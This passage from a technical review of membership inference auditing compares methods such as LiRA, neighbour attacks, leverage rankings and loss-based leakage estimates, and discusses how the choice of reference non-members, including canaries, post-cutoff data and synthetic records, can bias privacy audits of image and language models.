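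They also trained the models with no defence, with RelaxLoss, or with DP-SGD. RelaxLoss pushes the losses of members and non-members closer together. DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy, limits each record's effect on every update to the weights and adds noise. The baseline is an earlier audit method, designed for a single training run, that ranks records by a score such as the loss without adjusting for difficulty. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10.

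| Attack | No defence | RelaxLoss | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-run baseline | 23.4% | 1.1% | 0.65% |
| Test-set neighbours | 78.9% | 20.2% | 0.53% |
| Test-set neighbours, early checkpoint | 81.1% | 21.0% | 0.71% |
| Synthetic neighbours | 82.6% | 20.0% | 1.97% |
| Synthetic neighbours, early checkpoint | 85.0% | 21.5% | 2.51% |
| Offline LiRA | 97.0% | 69.2% | 12.2% |

On undefended models, the best version of the neighbour method found 85.0% of the members, against 97.0% for LiRA, which uses shadow models. It therefore missed about one in eight of LiRA's detections. It missed about 70% of them under RelaxLoss and about 80% under DP-SGD. The share missed under DP-SGD was about 70% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on CINIC-10. The neighbour method therefore works best on models that leak so much that almost any careful attack would detect it. A developer who has tried to limit leakage and wants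 to know whether it worked gets a figure that may be several times too low.

Test-set neighbours, the version closest to direct measurement with reference non-members, did worse than the one-run baseline under DP-SGD on all three datasets. They also did worse on undefended CIFAR-100, finding 74.9% of members to the baseline's 99.3%. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class to search. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for a record when the test set contains nothing suitably similar.

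The shortage of comparable records is likely to be worst for unusual ones, which are also the ones a model tends to memorise. Preen and Smith (2026) raise the same concern about quantile regression in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, since it may work poorly where few comparable records exist. For example, a hospital's unused records include few patients similar to one with a rare combination of conditions. An image generator can produce similar images for almost any photograph, but good generators do not exist for every kind of data.

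With DP-SGD, the best neighbour attack comes closer to LiRA when measured by epsilon than by TPR at a low FPR. On CIFAR-10, auditing with this attack gave an average lower bound on epsilon of 1.78, compared with 1.29 for the baseline and 2.99 for LiRA. Its bound was 60% of LiRA's, while its TPR was only 21% of LiRA's. Epsilon estimated this way reflects correct guesses about many records, including non-members, whereas TPR at a low FPR counts only the members that the attack identifies with confidence.

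Two design choices probably make the neighbour attack look stronger than it is. Rita and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for the image generator and reported the highest result, and they also chose the checkpoint that showed the most leakage. The search over settings matters more under DP-SGD than on undefended CIFAR-10 models, because under DP-SGD the attacks found few members and small differences decide which version looks best, while on the undefended models every version found more than three times as many members as the baseline.

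The wrong labels matter more, because offline LiRA found 97% of the mislabelled records here but only about 3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 members at the same FPR when Jebreel and colleagues ran it against overfitted models. Mislabelled records are a reasonable stand-in for the most exposed people in a dataset, but results on them are weak evidence of whether neighbours could pick out the much smaller share of correctly labelled members that LiRA finds.

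The figures rest on 16,000 member tests and 16,000 non-member tests across 64 models. A single model could not have produced them, because each model had only about 250 of the 500 records as non-members, so one false alarm would already give an FPR of 0.4%.

### Ranking the most exposed members by leverage

A developer may not need to identify every member if it can find the few most at risk. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derive a score that ranks training records by exposure using only the finished model. They begin with linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of a record's features to an outcome, because it has an exact formula for the effect of leaving out one record.

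The formula uses leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a record pulls the fitted model towards itself. If X is the table of all records' features and xᵢ is the row for record i, its leverage is

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ.

Records with unusual features have high leverage, since few others constrain the model in their part of the data. Training on a record shrinks the model's error on it by a factor of 1 − hᵢ:

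error when trained on = (1 − hᵢ) × error when left out.

The loss is the square of the error. The next table works through three hypothetical records.

| Record | Error when left out | Leverage | Loss when left out | Loss when trained on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual and hard to predict | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Common and hard to predict | 2 | 0.01 | 4 | 3.92 | 0.08 |
| Unusual and easy to predict | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

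An attacker who sees the loss can learn much about the record in the top row and little about the others. Exposure therefore depends on the product of leverage and error. Dorseuil and colleagues show that the expected gap is approximately 2ε²h̄ / (n − p). Here ε is the part of the record's outcome that the true relationship does not explain, h̄ measures how unusual the record's features are in the population, n is the number of records and p is the number of features. When records far outnumber features, doubling the dataset roughly halves the gap.

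Deep networks have no such exact formula, but most have a linear last layer. Dorseuil and colleagues treat that layer as a regression on the features from the earlier layers, and estimate how much each member's loss would rise if the developer removed it from the training data. This requires the weights and the values entering the last layer, so it suits a developer better than an outsider. On CIFAR-10, an estimate using the whole network took more than two hours per model, compared with 30 seconds for the last-layer estimate, and found fewer of the exposed records.

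To check the ranking, they trained 200 shadow models for each task and recorded how often LiRA guessed each record's membership correctly. They then took the 5% of members with the highest scores and counted how many of the 1% most exposed to LiRA were among them. A random 5% of members would include 5% of those records on average. The table compares ranking by training loss with ranking by leverage, with results averaged over 16 target models.

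| Data | Model | Ranked by training loss | Ranked by leverage and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images | Pre-trained network, new last layer | 74% | 90% |
| California house prices | Neural network | 52% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small image network | 54% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Larger image network | 24% | 37% |
| Building energy use | Neural network | 13% | 33% |
| Film-review sentences | Fine-tuned language model | 28% | 29% |
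| California house prices | Linear regression | 12% | 13% |
| Film-review sentences | Pre-trained network, new last layer | 11% | 8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Large image network | 22% | 18% |

The leverage-based ranking beat the loss on seven of the first eight tasks, although the building-energy result rests on a few records and varied widely between models. It did worse than the loss on ImageNet, and Dorseuil and colleagues suggest two reasons. The ImageNet models may have fitted their training data so closely that leverage added almost nothing to the loss, and a shortcut needed for the large last layer may also have hurt the estimate.

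On CIFAR-100, each model had 25,000 members, so the most exposed 1% were 250 records. A developer who checked the 1,250 records with the highest leverage would find about 92 of those 250 and miss about 158. With the blood-cell images, the developer would miss only one in ten. Leverage scores take far less compute than shadow models in both cases. Scoring one blood-cell model took 15 seconds, while training the 200 shadow models took 50 hours.

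A ranking also can't show how much a model leaks, because even a model that leaks nothing has a top 5%. Deleting the top-ranked records doesn't fix the problem either, because it often leaves others exposed in their place, an effect Dorseuil and colleagues cite from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest using the ranking to choose test records for an audit or to give some records more protection during training. A version of the score also works for records the model has not trained on, so a developer could check a new record before adding it to the training data.

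Features of the records alone may be a much poorer guide to leakage. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) studied synthetic text from differentially private generators. Across 42 groups of records, it tested text length, how unusual a text was, near-duplicates, rare phrases, and the density of names and numbers. None of the 210 tests found a relationship with leakage that survived correction for the number of tests. Leverage does better on ordinary models partly because it combines a record's features with the trained model's error on it. The setting also matters, since differential privacy is meant to keep any single record from standing out.

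### Estimating how much a whole model leaks

A developer comparing twenty ways of training a model needs one leakage figure for each, and can find out later whose records are exposed. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025; ICML 2026), Dodd, Shilov and colleagues predict LiRA's TPR from the target model's losses on its training and test data.

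Dodd and colleagues' method uses the one thing the loss attack does well, identifying non-members by their high losses. Members and non-members come from the same population, so about as many members as non-members should have been hard for the model. Those members are missing from the high-loss group because training lowered their losses until they looked like easy records. LiRA catches them because shadow models that did not train on them still give them high losses.

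The calculation takes four steps:

1. Run the training and test records through the target and note their losses.
2. Find the loss that only 0.1% of members exceed.
3. Measure the share of non-members above that loss. This is the true-negative rate (TNR), the share of non-members that the loss attack correctly rules out.
4. Multiply the TNR by a slope that Dodd and colleagues fitted on models they had already attacked with LiRA.

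Suppose a model has 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. The threshold is the loss that only 25 members exceed. If 3,000 non-members exceed it, the TNR is 12%. About 12% of members would also have exceeded it if the model had not trained on them. Only 0.1% do, so training moved about 11.9% of members from above the threshold to below it.

LiRA detects only some of the members that moved, and it detects more of them with more shadow models. The fitted trend gives a slope of about 0.62 for 64 shadow models, 0.75 for 128 and 0.875 for 256. The experiments used at most 64, so the last two values are extrapolated. The predicted TPR in the example is therefore about 7.4% for an attacker with 64 shadow models and 10.5% for one with 256. If the trend continues, a developer can use it to estimate the success of an attacker it lacks the compute to simulate.

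### Why one statistic does not suit every model

The high-loss group is informative only if training on a record makes a large difference to the model's behaviour on it. Dodd and colleagues explain when this happens using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. In that setting, the logarithm of LiRA's likelihood ratio for a record with true value y splits into two parts:

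log Λ = ½ ln(σ²_out / σ²_in) + [(y − μ_out)² / 2σ²_out − (y − μ_in)² / 2σ²_in]

Here μ_out and σ²_out are the mean and variance of the prediction when the record is not in the training data, and μ_in and σ²_in are the same quantities when it is. The variance term, before the square bracket, measures how much more certain the prediction becomes when the model trains on the record. If the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, this term alone multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4. The term in brackets measures how much closer the prediction moves to the true value.

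Image classifiers usually show a large drop in variance. Many hard pictures have no close match in the training data, so training on one greatly changes the model's prediction for it. Non-member losses therefore have a long tail of high values that member losses lack, and the TNR measures this tail.

The GPT-2 language models that Dodd and colleagues trained showed almost no drop in variance. Web text contains many near-duplicates, so the model would have learned most of what a document contains without training on it. A document's loss also averages over many words, most of which carry no sign of membership. The losses of members and non-members form two similar, roughly symmetric distributions, slightly apart. Few records lie in the tail, so the TNR is mostly noise. The AUC of the loss attack measures the distance between the distributions better because it uses every pair of member and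 non-member. In an example with 10,000 test records, Dodd and colleagues calculate that the AUC estimates this distance with about a third of the TNR's error.

The same mathematics shows how much a plain loss threshold can miss on a language model. LiRA compares a document with itself across models, so it only has to contend with the variation between training runs, σ_w. A loss threshold also has to contend with the variation in difficulty between documents, σ_b. The distance between members and non-members, as the loss attack sees it, is smaller than LiRA's by a factor of

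ρ = 1 / √(1 + σ_b² / σ_w²).

Suppose the standard deviation of difficulty across documents is three times that of one document's loss across runs, which makes ρ about 0.32. If LiRA's scores for members and non-members are 1.5 standard deviations apart, LiRA finds about 5.6% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. The loss attack's scores are then 0.47 standard deviations apart, and it finds about 0.44% of members, less than a tenth as many. Its AUC is still about 0.63, so the AUC can reveal leakage that the loss attack can't exploit at a low FPR. Converting that AUC to a TPR for LiRA requires knowing ρ, which depends on the model and the data.

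Dodd and colleagues choose between the AUC and the TNR by comparing the non-members' losses with a bell curve that has the same average but the members' spread. They measure the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, which runs from 0 to 1. They use the AUC if the distance is 0.5 or less, and the TNR if it is greater.

The five GPT-2 models had distances between 0.05 and 0.07, and the 37 image classifiers had distances between 0.35 and 0.89. The recommended cut-off of 0.5 would therefore assign some image classifiers to the AUC, although the team's own results favour the TNR for them. The team justifies the cut-off with a wider test that included 41 models trained with the RelaxLoss defence. With the best cut-off, 0.57, the rule had a typical error of 6.0 percentage points, against 7.4 for always using the TNR and 7.8 for always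 using the AUC. For models with a defence, the prediction is less certain than the main results suggest.

### How far off the estimate can be

Dodd and colleagues tested the method on 37 combinations of ten image-classifier designs and four datasets. For each combination, they ran online LiRA with 64 shadow models and compared its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% with the method's prediction. The next table gives the root-mean-square errors, which measure typical error size but weight large errors more heavily.

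| Predictor of LiRA's TPR | Shadow models needed | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| TNR of the loss attack | None | 3.6 |
| RMIA | 2 | 4.6 |
| AUC of the loss attack | None | 6.8 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | None | 8.6 |

The TNR predicted LiRA's result better than a real attack with two shadow models did. It took a median of 3 seconds per model, compared with about 40 minutes of GPU time for RMIA and 21 hours for LiRA. Unlike the TNR, RMIA also flags particular records for the developer.

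Results from Jebreel and colleagues also show why the AUC is a poor measure of leakage on image classifiers. Their loss attack had an AUC of 0.60 on the baseline CIFAR-10 models and 0.59 on the CIFAR-100 models with measures against overfitting, but at an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found more than three times as many members for the CIFAR-10 models as for the CIFAR-100 models.

The developer can skip training shadow models only because Dodd and colleagues had already trained them for other models. The slope comes from LiRA runs on those models, and its accuracy depends on how closely the developer's model resembles them. When Dodd and colleagues left out one classifier design at a time, fitted the slope on the rest and predicted the missing one, the error was 3.8 points. It rose to 6.4 points when they left out a whole dataset, partly because CIFAR-100 leaks the most, so predicting its leakage meant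 extending the line beyond the data it was fitted on.

The slope fitted on image classifiers had an error of 9.8 points on text classification and tables, including hospital stays and census records. It tended to overestimate leakage, which is the safer direction for an audit. Dodd and colleagues recommend refitting the slope for each family of tasks, which requires running LiRA on at least a few models in the family. There may be no refitted slope for an unusual kind of hospital record.

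For a model that leaks little, an error of 3.6 points may be larger than the leakage. LiRA's TPR was 2.7% on the better-trained CIFAR-10 models, 0.5% on those with transfer learning, and 0.1% to 0.3% on the traffic-sign models. If the estimate for the model with transfer learning were 3.6 points too high, the developer would think about 1,000 of the model's 25,000 members were exposed, when LiRA could find only 130. If the estimate for the 2.7% model were zero, which is off by less than the typical error, the developer would overlook about 680 exposed members.

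The error could be smaller for models like these, because the fitted line passes through zero and most of the large errors may come from leaky models. A curve that rises slowly at first and then more steeply fitted the 37 image models with an error of only 2.0 points, so the straight line probably overstates leakage at the low end. But an average error that includes very leaky models doesn't show how well the method separates a TPR of 0.5% from one of 2.7%, a difference that may decide whether a developer releases a sensitive model.

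The method is more dependable for ranking models. Within each of the four datasets, ranking the classifier designs by TNR gave nearly the same order as ranking them by LiRA, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.95. A developer can therefore compare the TNRs of several recipes, without any slope, to see which leaks least, and then train shadow models for the recipe it intends to use.

The evidence is weaker for language models. The AUC of the loss attack predicted LiRA's TPR with an error of 1.8 points across five GPT-2 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each attacked with 127 shadow models, but five models are few to fit a line to. Dodd and colleagues also tested eight Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found an error of 2.4 points. Running LiRA on these models would have taken too much computing power, so they predicted the result of RMIA with four shadow models.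 This supports the general relationship but doesn't show how much leakage a full LiRA attack on those models would find. Avoiding shadow models also saves more computation as the target model grows. For the largest GPT-2 model, they estimate 932 GPU-hours for the shadow models and about 5 for scoring the records.

### Estimating leakage from the weights alone

An assessor with a model but none of its data can't calculate these losses. Preen and Smith consider trusted research environments, which are secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. Researchers must show that a model is safe before taking it out. With many models waiting for approval, a score calculated from the weights alone would be convenient.

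They used WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that analyses the weight matrix of each layer. One of its measures is stable rank, the sum of the squares of the matrix's singular values divided by the square of the largest. Singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. A matrix with singular values of 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 3, while one with singular values of 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2. A high stable rank means the layer spreads its effect over many directions, which may leave it room to memorise individual records.

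Preen and Smith trained 44 simple networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records with 180 features. They varied the networks' size and training settings and attacked each with online LiRA and 64 shadow models. Stable rank had a rank correlation with LiRA's AUC of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on Volkert, compared with 0.68 and 0.54 for the gap between training and test accuracy. Part of stable rank's correlation may reflect the size of the networks, since larger matrices naturally have higher stable ranks.

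The results were much weaker for TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Stable rank had no relationship with this TPR on CIFAR-10, and on Volkert, networks with a higher stable rank had a lower TPR. The best of the other weight measures, combined with the accuracy gap, explained 19% of the variation in TPR between models on CIFAR-10 and 16% on Volkert. Preen and Smith fitted these relationships to the same 44 models they used to judge them, so these figures may be optimistic for a new model.

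They also tested whether weight measures could sort models into high and low risk, calling a model high-risk if LiRA's TPR was more than 15 times that of random guessing. The best single measure ranked a random high-risk model above a random low-risk one 79% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70% on Volkert. A research environment could use such a score to decide which models to test with LiRA first. But relying on it to clear models for release would miss too many leaky ones, and unlike the loss-based estimate, it can't be used to estimate how many people a model exposes.

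## Where reference non-members come from and how they mislead

For a fair comparison, the reference non-members should score like the members on a model trained on neither group. If the groups differ in anything besides membership, the audit's result mixes the effect of training with that difference, which is called distribution shift.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on records from 2015 to 2022 and uses records from 2024 as non-members. The hospital changed its diagnostic codes in between, so the model has higher losses on the newer records. The hospital sets its loss threshold so that 0.1% of the 2024 records fall below it. If 2% of the older records would have fallen below it even without being trained on, the measured TPR is about 2% at an FPR of 0.1% for a model that leaks nothing, which the usual conversion turns into an epsilon of about 3. If the non-members are instead mostly routine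 check-ups, which any model predicts easily, their low losses make the threshold stricter, so few members fall below it and a leaky model looks safe.

Assessors take non-members from four main sources:

| Source | What it assumes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Records left out by coin flip before training | Someone planned the audit before training and could spare the data | The developer |
| An ordinary test split | The split was random, and the training data contains no copies of the test records | The developer, and outsiders if the split is public |
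| Data published after the training cutoff | The cutoff date is right, and newer data resembles older data | Anyone |
| Synthetic records | The generator imitates real data well, or the assessor can measure how badly it fails | Anyone with part of the training data |

### Leaving records out by coin flip

A developer can make the comparison fair by choosing at random, before training, which records to leave out. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, turned this into an audit of differential privacy that trains the model only once:

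1. Choose a set of records to serve as canaries. Flip a fair coin for each one, and include it in the training data on heads.
2. Train the model on the included canaries and the rest of the training data.
3. Score every canary. In the black-box version, the score is the canary's loss on the untrained model minus its loss on the finished one.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
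5. Convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on epsilon.

The coin flip does not depend on what a record contains, just as random assignment in a drug trial does not depend on the patient. Any difference between included and excluded canaries therefore comes from training or from chance, and chance matters less as the number of canaries grows.

Earlier audits trained hundreds of models with and without a single record. Some researchers had already tested many records on one model to save compute, but they had no proof that this was valid, because records that share a model do not give independent results. Steinke and colleagues supplied the proof. If training satisfies differential privacy with a given epsilon and a negligible delta, the auditor can expect to do no better than someone whose guesses are each right, independently, with probability

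e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

An epsilon of 1 limits an auditor's expected accuracy to 73%, and an epsilon of 4 limits it to 98.2%. An auditor who gets 900 of 1,000 guesses right has ruled out an epsilon of 1. An auditor who gets 98.2% of 10,000 guesses right can say with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least 3.87.

A test of the audit on CIFAR-10 randomised 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. In the most favourable setting, the auditor saw every intermediate model and could insert artificial weight updates. The lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for models whose theoretical limits were 1, 2, 4 and 8. At the limit of 8, the audited model reached 76% accuracy, compared with 78% without the audit.

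Steinke and colleagues obtained much weaker bounds when the auditor could insert only ordinary images and see only the final model, and the bounds weakened further as they added more training data. They suggest that the black-box attacks may simply be poor. The attacks' scores did not account for how hard each record was, a weakness that Liu and colleagues later reduced with quantile regression.

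Random inclusion leaves about half of the canaries out of training. With 5,000 canaries, about 2,500 are non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to two or three false alarms. To get the 10,000 scoring non-members in the earlier audit example, a developer would have to randomise 20,000 records and train without half of them. Liu and colleagues also tested a variant by Mahloujifar and colleagues that produces more non-members for each member. It sorts the canaries into sets and trains on one randomly chosen canary from each set, and the auditor then guesses which one. Neither design was clearly better in the black-box setting.

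Only someone who controls the training data can randomise which records are included, and only before training begins. A developer preparing a model for release can do this, unless it has already trained on all its data. An outsider usually gets access to a finished model whose training data someone else chose, and can randomise only records that it plants itself, for example on a website that the developer may later copy.

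Researchers can also use models that others have trained on data with randomised insertions. *Hubble* (2025) describes a suite of language models built for this purpose. Its developers took book passages, biographies and test questions and inserted each into the training data a random number of times, sometimes zero, so nobody can tell from a text alone whether the model trained on it.

### Test splits

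A test set drawn at random from the same pool as the training data serves the same purpose as the coin flips, and most developers already have one. If the test set instead comes from the most recent year, a different hospital or records that staff have checked more carefully, the members and reference non-members come from different distributions.

Some public language models come with random splits of members and non-members. The Pile, a large text collection, has an official test set, and the Pythia models trained on its training set are a common target for attacks. *Hubble* reports that most attacks do only marginally better than guessing on that split. The DataComp projects trained image and language models on random samples of much larger pools, in some cases 0.1% of the pool. The developers of many of these models filtered the sample before training, so an assessor has to apply the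 same filter to the non-members.

Near-copies, like exact duplicates, make leakage look smaller in an audit, even when the split is random. If the training data contains a lightly edited version of a test record, the test record may score like a member. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a positive score can therefore reflect exposure to a family of similar records, and does not prove that the model trained on one exact record. A developer can avoid underestimating leakage by grouping near-copies before the split and flipping one coin per group to decide whether it goes into training.

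### Data from after the training cutoff

Outsiders who study commercial language models rarely have a random split of members and non-members. Many have instead taken members from sources the developer probably used, and non-members from material published after the training data was collected. The newer material differs from the older in ways unrelated to the model.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much this matters on eight published benchmarks. They built "blind" guessers that use only the text of each record and never query the target model. The first extracts the dates in a text and calls it a member if they all fall before a threshold. The second is a classifier that learns which words are typical of members. The third finds short strings that are common among members and rare among non-members,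 then labels any record containing one a member. The team trained the classifiers on part of each benchmark and tested them on the rest, so they couldn't succeed by memorising the answers.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
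| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA has the most obvious flaw. Its members are Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members are pages from after the start of 2023, so a rule based only on dates identified 52.3% of members. On the first arXiv benchmark, labeling papers as members if they cited only work from before 2022 identified 10.6% of members with no false positives.

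Closer matching reduced the problem but did not remove it. The second arXiv benchmark compared papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February ones to contain its name or a phrase tied to one conference's submission deadline. The Gutenberg benchmark matched books by publication year, but Project Gutenberg changed the format of the web links in its prefaces after the members were collected and before the non-members were added. Even using only the text of the books, a guesser found 16.6% of members at an FPR of 1%.

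LAION-MI was the most careful attempt to remove the shift between members and non-members. Its non-members are foreign-language captions translated into English, filtered to a subset that a classifier found hard to tell from members on average. But the translation program never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, which appeared in 0.3% of the members' captions. Such rare features barely affect the classifier's average performance, but they are enough to identify some members at a low false positive rate.

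Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations provide no evidence of how much the models leak. They are right about the benchmarks, but the attacks may still extract something from a model. The table is not a fair comparison of methods, because the blind classifiers had labelled members and non-members to learn from and many of the attacks did not. On three of the benchmarks the margin was under one percentage point. Still, an attack's success is poor evidence of leakage if a blind classifier does as well without the model.

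Later benchmarks have repeated the mistake. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) extended the blind test to images and to newer text benchmarks. For images, it gave a simple classifier features such as colour, texture and repeated shapes, with no information from any target model.

| Benchmark | Best published attack, AUC | Blind classifier, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 0.998 | 0.999 |
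| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| VL-MIA-Text, 64 word fragments | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| VL-MIA-Flickr (photographs) | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA-Flickr-2k (photographs) | 0.740 | 0.986 |
| VL-MIA-DALL-E (images) | 0.840 | 0.999 |

The blind classifier beat the published attack on four of the eight benchmarks that had a published figure. The attack did better on VL-MIA-Text, but the blind classifier's AUC of 0.955 there leaves little room to measure leakage. WikiMIA-hard was much closer to a fair test.

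Emelyanov and colleagues tested the pictures in LAION-MI and found the dataset mostly free of shift, with a TPR of 1.11% at an FPR of 1%. Das and colleagues had tested the captions of the same records and found a TPR of 8.9% at that FPR. A blind test that succeeds proves that members and non-members differ, but one that fails shows only that its classifier found no difference. An assessor should therefore try several classifiers on every part of the record that the target model sees, and measure them at the same low FPR as the attack.

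*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead repeats the whole audit on a second model whose training data contains none of the records under test. Any success there must come from differences between the groups, so only the extra accuracy on the target model counts as leakage. This catches differences that affect a model even if a simple classifier misses them, but it requires a second model of the same kind, which may take as much compute as training a shadow model.

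### Synthetic non-members

A hospital that contributed records to a shared model may want to know how much the model leaks about its own patients. It knows which of its records are members, but it had no say in the training and may have no comparable records left over. Artificial canaries would not answer its question, because they measure leakage on records designed to stand out. Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024), in *PANORAMIA*, propose that the hospital generate its non-members:

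1. Train a generative model on part of the known members.
2. Use it to produce as many synthetic records as there are members remaining.
3. Train two classifiers to tell members from synthetic records. The baseline classifier sees only the record. The attack classifier also sees the target model's loss on it.
4. Test both on fresh pairs of one member and one synthetic record, with a coin flip deciding which of the two they see.
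5. Measure leakage by how much better the attack does than the baseline.

No generator is perfect, so a classifier can recognise some members simply because they look real. The baseline is meant to measure this effect so that the assessor can subtract it. Kazmi and colleagues describe the generator's quality by a number c. A generator is c-close to the real data if the probability it gives to every possible record is at least e^(−c) times the record's real probability. A perfect generator has a c of zero. If the generator is c-close and the target satisfies differential privacy with parameter epsilon, the two classifiers' expected precision has these limits:

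- Baseline: e^c / (1 + e^c)
- Attack: e^(c + ε) / (1 + e^(c + ε))

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the baseline's precision implied a c of at least 2.44, which corresponds to a precision of about 92%. The baseline could thus pick out some real photographs very reliably without seeing the target model. When the target was a classifier that had made 100 passes over its data, the attack implied a c + ε of at least 3.60, or a precision of about 97%. PANORAMIA estimates leakage as the difference, 1.16.

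The next table compares these estimates with results from real non-members. One comparison uses the same attack, and the other uses the one-run audit by Steinke and colleagues with a simple loss score.

| Target model | PANORAMIA | Same attack, real non-members | One-run audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 20 passes | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Image classifier, 100 passes | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
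| GPT-2 language model, 37 passes | 0.22 | 1.04 | 2.82 |
| GPT-2 language model, 150 passes | 2.40 | 3.60 | 5.73 |

The method worked well on images, and it can use far more test records than an audit limited by its supply of real non-members. With larger test sets, its estimate for the 100-pass image classifier rose to 2.62, compared with 2.23 for the one-run audit. On text, it missed more than half of the leakage the one-run audit found. On tables, the form of most hospital records, its results varied too much to be conclusive.

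The estimate isn't a lower bound on epsilon, as Kazmi and colleagues acknowledge, because the baseline shows only that c is at least 2.44. If the true c were 3.0, up to 0.56 of the measured 1.16 would come from flaws in the generator. The team therefore gave the baseline the loss of a helper model trained on synthetic records. On CIFAR-10 this raised the lower bound on c by as much as 1.19, and a weaker baseline would have left that whole amount in the leakage estimate. Anyone using the method has to put as much effort into the baseline as into the attack.

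### Accusations about a single record

Even well-matched non-members may not let an author prove in court that a company trained a model on a particular book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* that no membership inference attack can give convincing evidence that a commercial model was trained on particular data, because nobody can establish the attack's FPR.

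When an author tests whether a model was trained on their book, the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the attack would flag the book if the developer had trained the model without it. Estimating this would require training new models on the same data minus the book. The author doesn't know the rest of the training data or the recipe, and each new model would be enormously expensive. Authors and researchers therefore measure how often the attack flags other records that the model has not seen, which is a different quantity.

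Zhang and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose that models trained without the book have a loss of 0 on it half the time and a loss of 1 the other half, depending on chance events in training, and that they always have a loss of 1 on every other unseen record. An attack that flags any loss below 0.5 would have a measured FPR of zero on the other records, but it would wrongly flag the book as training data half the time.

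To get around the problem, the team considers comparing the book with later publications, but this brings in the shifts that Das and colleagues found. Choosing records from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the shift, but it works only for recent documents. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, and the developer may have collected that source years earlier, in which case the documents under test were never in the training data. Recent documents have also had less time to be copied across the web, so a model is less likely to have memorised them.

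The third way is to compare the published text with drafts that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a work changes the rest of the training data. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the real name a much higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A lower loss on the real text than on the alternative would therefore not show that the model had trained on the books.

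The argument still allows sound tests, and one of them uses the same randomisation as a one-run audit. A publisher can add a random nine-digit number to an article, hidden where only automated crawlers will read it. After the model comes out, the publisher ranks the model's loss on that number against its losses on the other possible numbers. If the model never trained on the number, the number is a random draw from the possible ones, so its chance of being among the k lowest of N losses is at most k/N, whatever the model and its training data. Inferring training from a rank in the lowest 1% therefore has an FPR of at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues also accept tests that use hidden statistical watermarks in the text or that get the model to reproduce long passages word for word.

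Most of this objection does not apply to a developer's audit. The developer already knows which records are members and does not need to convince anyone about any single record. It wants to know how often an attack flags records that this particular model did not train on, which it can measure on randomly excluded records. If the unlucky book were one of 10,000 such records, its 50% chance of a false alarm would add only 0.005 percentage points to the expected FPR. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that audits remain sound when the auditor controls which records go into training.

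The objection does apply to a developer who takes non-members from after the cutoff, since those records are not a random sample of the data the model might have trained on. It also limits what a developer can conclude about individuals. An audit with an FPR of 0.1% doesn't show that each person has a 0.1% chance of a false accusation, because some records may be classified as members with almost any model.

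Claims about a whole collection need much less evidence than claims about one document. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open language model OLMo 2, found that for most kinds of text the error rates were too high to support an accusation about an individual document, and that differences between subject areas could be mistaken for evidence of membership. But a paired test needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, given exact knowledge of how the model would have behaved without the training. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise limits the expected share of mistakes in a set of identified records rather than certifying each one.

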